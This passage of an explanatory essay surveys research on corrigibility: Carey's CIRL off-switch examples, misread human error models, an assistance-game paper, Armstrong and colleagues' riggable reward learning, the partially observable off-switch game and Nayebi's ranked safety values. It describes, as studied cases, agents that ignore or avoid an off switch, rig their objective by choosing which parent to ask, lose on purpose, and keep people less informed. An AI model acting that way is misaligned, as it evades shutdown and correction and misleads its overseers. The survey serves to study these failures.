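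The agent also overestimates the value of information. It calculates that learning which of its two candidates is true would be worth 7, but the answer is worth nothing because every option it would consider returns −20.

If the robot had given the missing possibility even a 1% probability, one press of the switch by someone who errs 5% of the time would have raised that probability to about 16%. C would then have been worth about −0.7, and shutting down would have been better than any action the robot could have taken immediately.

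Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of a similar failure caused by a sign error. A robot chooses between a safe route, which returns 1, and a risky one, which returns 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that makes it score the risky route as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot takes that route whatever the person recommends, because it scores the route at 2 or more. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the loss is 50, which lowers the average return by 2.5. The other cases return at most 2, so the average return is negative whatever the person does.

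Carey then considers several ways to add an off switch:

- If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, the faulty robot ignores the switch and the average stays negative.
- If the robot must obey, the person can recommend the safe route and shut down any robot that takes the other one. This returns 0.9 on average.
- If the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it does so, and the average is negative again.
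- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it lets people switch it off, but so do the robots that work properly. The average return to the person is 0.
- If the robot gets exactly as much for shutting down as it expected from carrying on, the result depends on trivial details. The switch works if avoiding it costs the robot slightly more than leaving it alone, and fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain.

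Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, which none of these versions guarantees.

### Misreading what people do

Even if the list of candidates is complete, the robot may misinterpret people's responses. Suppose U is again equally likely to be 10 or −6.

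| Person's true error rate | Rate the robot assumes | Gain it expects from waiting | Real gain from waiting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | −0.2 | 2.6 | acts at once |
| 50% | 5% | 2.6 | −1 | waits |

The robot bypasses a reliable person in the first row and defers to someone who is guessing in the second. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human error does much less damage if the robot knows exactly how people err than if its model of them is wrong.

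Testing that model may not reveal the fault. One proposal is for the robot to follow instructions for a trial period, and to keep following them afterwards if it has predicted them badly. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish between a good action and a bad one. During the trial, a person always chooses the good action, and the robot predicts every choice correctly because the two actions look the same to it. After the trial, it stops following instructions and takes the bad action every time.

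*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the July 2026 paper on assistance games, describes a subtler misreading. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block first, then the robot places the last one.

A standard robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the second could start in either position. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 20% rises to only 33%, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the second shape. A block on top would have made it more confident that the person wanted the second shape. If b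 is below one third, the person cannot get the first shape whatever they do.

The paper instead proposes a robot that expects people to choose actions it will understand. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would place a block on top, because that can't be misread, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. This interpretation lets the person get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. The paper proves that this approach is optimal in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. In such games, the robot can find its policy about as quickly as if it already knew the goal.

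This also depends on a model of how people behave. If people in fact act as though they were alone, and 20% of them want the first shape, the standard robot builds the right shape 80% of the time and the new one only 60%. The paper replies that the new robot is more responsive even when its model is wrong, so people have more control over the result. "Corrigible" has a narrower meaning here than in the off-switch game. It means that people can redirect the robot from one goal on its list to another, but the paper doesn't consider whether they can switch it off.

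### Choosing whom to ask

An agent may also be able to influence which objective it learns. Suppose an office assistant doesn't know whether its employer wants reports written quickly or thoroughly, and considers each equally likely. Quick reports are easy, so the assistant earns 10 for pursuing speed if the employer wants speed. It earns 1 for pursuing thoroughness if the employer wants thoroughness, and nothing for pursuing the wrong objective. It can ask either a manager who always says "speed" or one who always tells the truth.

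Compare an assistant that adopts whatever objective it hears with one that updates by Bayes' rule:

| Manager asked | Adopts the answer: average final belief in speed | Adopts the answer: return it expects | Bayes' rule: average final belief in speed | Bayes' rule: return it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "speed" | 100% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Always truthful | 50% | 5.5 | 50% | 5.5 |

The first assistant asks the manager who always says "speed". It expects to average 10, but the employer wants thorough reports half the time, so it actually averages 5. The Bayesian assistant asks the truthful manager, because the other manager's answer gives it no information about what the employer wants.

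The Bayesian assistant's average belief stays at its starting value of 50% in both rows. The proof of Good's theorem relies on this same property. It holds for every question and every action, so the agent can't choose an action to shift its belief in a predictable direction.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this into a test for any way of learning a reward function. They describe a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that it gives each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. They then define two properties:

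- A process is *unriggable* if the agent expects to end up with the same mean reward function whatever policy it follows. Formally, Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R, summed over histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π. This must hold from every point in the history onwards. Otherwise, the process is *riggable*.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the history matters only as evidence of those facts. In symbols, P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over possible environments. Otherwise, the process is *influenceable*.

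In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1, and accepts the answer as final. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

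If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of each career is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. An agent can exploit this kind of influence. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead of its own. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it does better to switch and then lose on purpose, since losing is much easier than winning.

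### What the theorems say

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because it updates by Bayes' rule. The first main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same mean reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments and some strange reward functions. For example, matching the independent parents requires a reward of 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both would say "banker".

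The second theorem concerns agents that make choices certain to lose them reward. Suppose the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have scored better under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. An agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice like this. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward in this way.

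Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small gridworld where each step had a penalty of 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the first parent's answer. The other agent used a counterfactual rule, under which the right career is whatever the mother would say if a default policy asked her. The returns in the table use the mother's answer as the true objective.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true return | Return with the counterfactual rule |
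|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent expects 4.9. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but the process changes its objective only if it asks, so it avoids asking.

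The counterfactual rule can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's reward is whatever someone writes on a piece of paper in an hour, the agent can write it itself. It can't change its reward this way if the reward is what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. But designers then have to define the counterfactual correctly in advance, along with terms such as "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the process from the agent may therefore also stop people from correcting it.

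The Bayesian assistant's protection is also limited, because the average uses the assistant's own probabilities. If it wrongly believed that both managers were truthful, it would expect a final belief of 50% whichever one it asked. An observer who knew the managers would predict that asking the first would bring the assistant's belief to 100%.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

All of these failures involve some fault in what the robot believes or how it learns. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may have good reason not to wait even when its beliefs are correct and the person never errs. This can happen when each knows something the other doesn't.

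In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has code that works on just one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
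| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the robot runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The person then knows that a request means newer code, and allows it only on version 2.0. This is the best they can do without talking to each other.

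If the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, the robot can always wait without losing anything. If the robot knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to wait. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with three versions, the robot always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average return is 1. If the person sees the whole number, the robot's best policy is to run one kind of code without asking, and the average return rises to 4/3.

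Letting the robot send messages can have the same effect. If the robot can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. But if it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn a robot that always defers into one that almost never does.

Extra information never lowers the best return that a person and a robot can achieve together, just as a free answer never lowers the best return that a single agent can achieve. But this result assumes that the person draws the right conclusion from being asked. If the person ignores what a request implies, giving them more information can lower the return, so the robot may have a reason to keep them less informed.

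### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer who wants the robot to wait in all these cases can't rely on the value of information alone. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single reward with five separate ones in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. No gain on the task can make up for a loss on deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in the one-round game with partial information, and extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves.

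This robot obeys whether or not it expects people to be right, so it will sometimes accept a mistaken correction. For the robot that was 95% sure of its action, waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time would lower the average return by 0.19. In the file example, always waiting would lower it by 0.75. The advantage is that the robot's willingness to stop no longer depends on its uncertainty about the task, though it does depend on whether designers specified deference correctly and whether the robot learned it accurately.
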